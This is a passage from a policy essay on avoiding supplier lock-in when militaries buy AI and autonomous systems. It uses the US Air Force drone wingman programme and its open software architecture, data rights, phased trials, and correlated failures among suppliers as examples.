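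That calculation treats a dropped method as permanently lost. If the 300 million is instead a loss of 60 million a year over five years, and engineers could revive the method after a delay, keeping it available saves only the losses during the delay. The table gives the average gain or loss in millions of dollars.

| Delay in reviving the method | 5% chance of needing it | 10% chance | 20% chance |
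|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | −17 | −14 | −8 |
| 2 years | −14 | −8 | +4 |
| 4 years | −8 | +4 | +28 |
| 5 years or more | −5 | +10 | +40 |

The ministry should pay if the probability multiplied by the delay in years is more than one third. At a probability of 10 percent, the delay must exceed three years and four months. Reviving a method also costs money, so the table slightly understates the case for keeping it. By this reasoning, a ministry need not pay much to keep rival language models available, because civilian customers already pay for them and the Pentagon moved to several of them within months. It may, however, have to pay for a second supplier of drone software.

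An alternative is also worth less if it is expensive to adopt. If switching to the second method costs 100 million, the saving falls to 200 million and the expected gain only just covers the 20 million. Open interfaces and rights to technical data lower the cost of switching.

The probability is the hardest number to estimate, and the people who know a programme best have reasons to underestimate it. In *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* (Texas National Security Review), Lin (2026) points out that programme managers care first about their programme's survival, so they have little reason to be candid about its problems. Lin also describes a "fallacy of the last move", the belief that an enemy will not answer a new weapon. American officials made this mistake when they expected the Soviet Union to take a long time to match their missiles with several warheads.

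### Open interfaces

In a modular open system, the main parts connect through published standards, so engineers can replace one part without redesigning the rest. US law requires weapons programmes to use this approach "to the maximum extent practicable". The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, reviewed 20 programmes in *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2025). GAO found that 14 were using the approach to at least some extent, while others objected to the added cost and time of the design work.

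Those objections may have been right, but none of the 20 programmes had formally compared the costs with the benefits, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Says DOD Must Improve Modular Open Systems Use in Weapons Development*. GAO also found that the Pentagon did not consistently coordinate these decisions across programmes, so it may have missed chances to share parts.

The US Air Force is applying the approach to its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, drone wingmen that will fly with crewed fighters. It plans to buy at least 150 by the end of the decade and eventually about 1,000. Each aircraft has flight software, which keeps it stable and safe, and separate mission software, which works out how to carry out a fighter pilot's basic instructions. A company can therefore change a drone's tactics without risking its basic airworthiness. The government owns the standard that connects the two kinds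 of software, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture. A consortium that included the Air Force developed the standard and a kit for companies writing mission software, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Air Force Validates Software Architecture for Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program*.

Companies have flown several combinations of aircraft and mission software.

| When | Aircraft and maker | Mission software | Result |
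|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | MQ-20 test jet, General Atomics | The government's own, and Shield AI's Hivemind | Switched in flight |
| Announced June 2025 | MQ-20 | The government's own, then Hivemind | Switched in flight, with a simulated shoot-down |
| February 2026 | YFQ-42A wingman, General Atomics | Collins Aerospace's Sidekick | Flew with outside software |
| 24 February 2026 | YFQ-44A wingman, Anduril | Hivemind, then Anduril's Lattice | Switched in flight |
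| Reported November 2026 | Several wingmen | Hivemind | Flew in formation and practised long-range air combat |

The MQ-20 results come from the aircraft's manufacturer, General Atomics, which reported them in *GA-ASI Flies Government Reference Autonomy Stack at Orange Flag 25-1* and *Newest Groundbreaking GA-ASI Autonomous Jet Demo Includes Successful Simulated Shoot-Down*. *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight* (Air & Space Forces Magazine) covers the February flights, and *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) covers the formation flight.

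On 24 February the YFQ-44A flew a set of tests with Hivemind, then switched to Lattice and repeated them before landing. But engineers had prepared both programs for that aircraft beforehand, which is much of the work of changing suppliers. In *MQ-20 Avenger Tests 'Hivemind' AI In Orange Flag Exercise*, a Shield AI spokesperson told TWZ that integrating the government's software into the MQ-20 took "about three weeks". Open Arsenal's project page for the standard, *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)*, promises swaps between aircraft in hours. Both figures are plausible if the first covers fitting a program to an aircraft and the second covers moving one that already fits. A harder test would be to give the standard to a company that had never seen the aircraft and time how long it took to get its software flying a full mission.

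In February the Air Force was not considering Lattice for the first batch of wingmen, but by June Anduril was one of three companies competing to supply their mission software. The standard evidently left room for a late entrant, although Anduril already knew the aircraft because it had built it. Aircraft makers also integrate the mission software, so Anduril has to fit its competitors' programs to its own aircraft and has a commercial reason to make its own software run best.

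A standard can itself cause lock-in. Every company must comply with the Air Force's architecture, which treats flying and tactics as separate jobs. If a laboratory trained a single neural network to go straight from the sensors to the controls, the network could not be divided in this way. The laboratory could not sell it to the programme without an exemption, even if it fought better than any divided system. The Air Force did something similar when it imposed the APT language on machine tool users who already had simpler languages that worked.

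The new architecture is less restrictive than APT, because it standardises the connections and leaves companies free to choose their methods. The government can also revise it without buying out an owner. Spending a small part of the Air Force's research budget on designs that do not follow the standard, and testing them against compliant ones, would further reduce the risk of lock-in. The architecture is too new for anyone to know whether the Air Force will change it when a better design does not fit.

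### Rights to data

Open connections do not help if only one company knows how the part behind them works. Vendor lock means depending on one supplier because nobody else has the information or the legal right to do the work. In 2006 GAO found that the Army and Air Force had trouble carrying out their maintenance plans for some weapons because they lacked rights to the technical data. In 2023 it listed missing technical data among the reasons for poor maintenance of the F-35 fighter. Shortages of parts and delays in setting up repair depots also contributed, and only about 55 percent of the aircraft were fit for a mission that March.

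Under American procurement rules, the government's rights to technical data depend largely on who paid for development. If the government paid for everything, it can generally give the data to any company. If the supplier paid, the government can usually use the data itself but not pass it to a competitor. If both paid, the government can normally share the data with other companies doing government work. These rules give the government fairly weak rights over commercial AI, since private investors paid for most of its development.

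The records an AI system collects in service may matter more than its code. Suppose a ministry owns a drone's flight recordings, the labels people have added to them and the results of past tests. A new company can then train its software on the recordings and take the same tests as the current supplier. If the current supplier owns the records, competitors will find its product harder to match with each year it is in use.

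The Air Force owns the architecture of its drone wingmen but will license the mission software. The contracts described in *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* (U.S. Air Force, 2026) require it to pay the full licence fee only if the software gives pilots what they need, so it can stop paying for a poor product. But a licence does not normally let the buyer hand one company's code to another for repair, so the Air Force would have to replace poor software entirely.

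Data rights are cheapest before a ministry chooses a supplier, because bidders are still competing. The contract can fix a price for the data and let the ministry decide later whether to buy. Suppose the data would cost $40 million at that price, but $200 million if the ministry had to bargain with an established supplier. The option would then save $160 million if the ministry needed the data, so paying $5 million for it is worthwhile if the chance of needing the data is above 5/160, or about 3 percent.

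Some companies will refuse such terms. An AI developer that sells the same model to millions of civilians would risk its whole business if a ministry passed the model's files to a rival. A ministry could let that developer keep its model and insist on owning the prompts, records and tests. It could then use these to move to another model without needing the old one.

### Trials before commitment

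Rights and interfaces make switching easier, but they do not keep a second supplier in business. Lin recommends paying for new technology in phases, so that spending follows demonstrated progress. Managers would set points at which a project must meet a technical standard or stop, and outside experts would review it early and throughout. Phasing also makes it much cheaper to fund rival designs side by side, though Lin does not propose doing so.

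Suppose a design costs 100 million dollars to develop and has a 30 percent chance of working, and a trial costing the first 10 million would show whether it works. A ministry that stops after a failed trial spends 37 million on average, instead of 100 million. It could also run trials of two different designs, each with these costs and odds, and finish developing one that works. If their chances are independent, at least one works 51 percent of the time, and the ministry spends about 66 million on average, a third less than if it had committed to one design at the start.

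The savings depend on a trial that can expose a system's failures. Lin recounts that Project Maven trained an experimental program on images of a single missile seen at an angle, then tested it on several missiles seen from almost directly above. The program was right about 25 percent of the time, yet it reported 90 percent confidence in its wrong answers. Testing it on more images like the training set would not have revealed this. In another case, marines evaded a person-detection system by hiding under cardboard boxes, carrying a small tree and turning somersaults for more than 1,000 feet.

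Outside reviewers have less reason than a programme's staff to avoid such tests. The US Army spent at least 19 billion dollars on Future Combat Systems, a network of vehicles, drones and sensors, before cancelling it. Researchers at RAND found that the programme's managers had felt a need to stay positive instead of dwelling on problems.

Strict milestones can also eliminate a good design that improves late, just as combat can eliminate drones whose designs are unfinished. A reviewer could reduce this risk by judging an unfamiliar design against its own plan for the first few stages, and comparing it with the established design only once both are mature. Lin's other proposal, many small experiments by units in the field, leaves more room for exploration. Lin estimates that the Pentagon spends less than 1 percent of its procurement and research budget on such local work, or less than about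 $3.8 billion of the $384.3 billion budget for 2026.

The Air Force's wingman programme funds several suppliers in parallel and in phases. Six companies have contracts that let the Air Force order mission software from any of them for six years. Anduril, Collins and Shield AI also received money for a first six-month competition. The Air Force will then keep one or two of them for another six months and choose a main supplier by summer 2027, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*.

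The Air Force risks losing its alternatives after that choice. It will still have the right to buy from the losing companies, but that right is worth very little if a company has disbanded its team. This would be like holding the option in the earlier example without paying the 20 million that keeps the second method available. Other work may keep the losing teams together, since nine companies have early development contracts for the next batch of wingmen. If it does not, the Air Force could pay one losing company to update its software and fly it a few times a year.

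The contest to build the aircraft shows why the money matters. In 2024 the Air Force gave General Atomics and Anduril contracts to develop it, but said that Boeing, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman could still compete to produce it. In 2026 it invited all five to bid again and chose the same two (Mehta and Marrow, 2026, *Air Force picks General Atomics, Anduril to build first CCA drone wingmen*). The official in charge insisted that this was a completely new competition, but the winners had spent two years building and flying their aircraft with government support. Their designs may already have been the best in 2024, or may have become the best by 2026 because of that support.

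### When several suppliers share a weakness

Buying from two companies gives little protection if both fail for the same reason. Suppose each of two guidance programs has a 10 percent chance of failing against a new kind of jamming. If the failures are independent, both fail 1 percent of the time. If half of each program's risk comes from a cause they share, such as the same training data, both fail about 5.3 percent of the time. Adding a third supplier with the same weakness reduces the chance that all of them fail only to about 5 percent.

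Software written by separate teams often fails on the same inputs. In a 1986 experiment, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers independently write the same missile-defence program, then ran each version on a million test cases. Versions failed on the same cases far more often than chance would explain, because some parts of the problem were hard for everyone. AI developers have more in common than those programmers did, since they use similar methods and chips and sometimes train their models on the output of each other's models. The companies working on the wingman aircraft also use the same government reference code, so an error in that code could spread to all of them.

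A ministry can look for shared weaknesses by comparing which cases each product gets wrong, not just how many. If two programs score 90 percent and miss the same targets, buying both adds almost nothing. A program that scores 85 percent might be a better second purchase if it misses different targets. Paying for a different method is likely to help more than paying for another version of the same software. For example, a ministry could buy drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable alongside drones with terminal guidance.

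### Cost, speed and racing

Two suppliers usually cost more than one, partly because each gets less practice. If every doubling of output cuts the cost of an aircraft by 10 percent, splitting an order equally between two makers raises the average cost by about 11 percent. The Air Force says its wingmen will cost less than about 30 million dollars each, so the extra cost for 150 aircraft would be at most about half a billion dollars. Competition may offset some of this by lowering prices, but outsiders cannot check because the actual prices are classified.

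Supporting more than one design makes a single fault less likely to stop the whole programme. After a YFQ-42A crashed in April 2026, test flights of that design stopped for about six weeks, until engineers had corrected the software. If the Air Force had been developing only that design, it would have had no drone wingman to test during those weeks. The Air Force still awarded the production contracts four months early. Supporting two aircraft and buying the software separately therefore did not make the programme late, though a single design might have been ready sooner.

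Some of these methods take very little time, which matters because a government that believes it is racing may refuse any delay. Lawyers can write data rights into a contract while engineers work on the design, and two teams can run their trials at once. A country in a hurry may even have more reason to pay for a second approach, because it has no time to start again if the first fails. In the Manhattan Project, for example, scientists first planned to set off a plutonium bomb by firing one piece of plutonium into another, while a small group studied crushing a plutonium core with explosives. In 1944 they discovered that the first method would not work with the plutonium their reactors made, so they moved most of their effort to the second and tested it successfully in July 1945.

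Independent review is harder to protect in a race, because a reviewer who finds a fault can delay delivery. To limit delays, the programme's leaders could have reviewers work alongside the engineers and let them stop the project only at a few agreed points. Leaders in a hurry may still overrule them, as the skipped tests of the V-22 Osprey suggest. Reviewers would be harder to ignore if they reported to someone outside the programme and its managers could not cut their budget.
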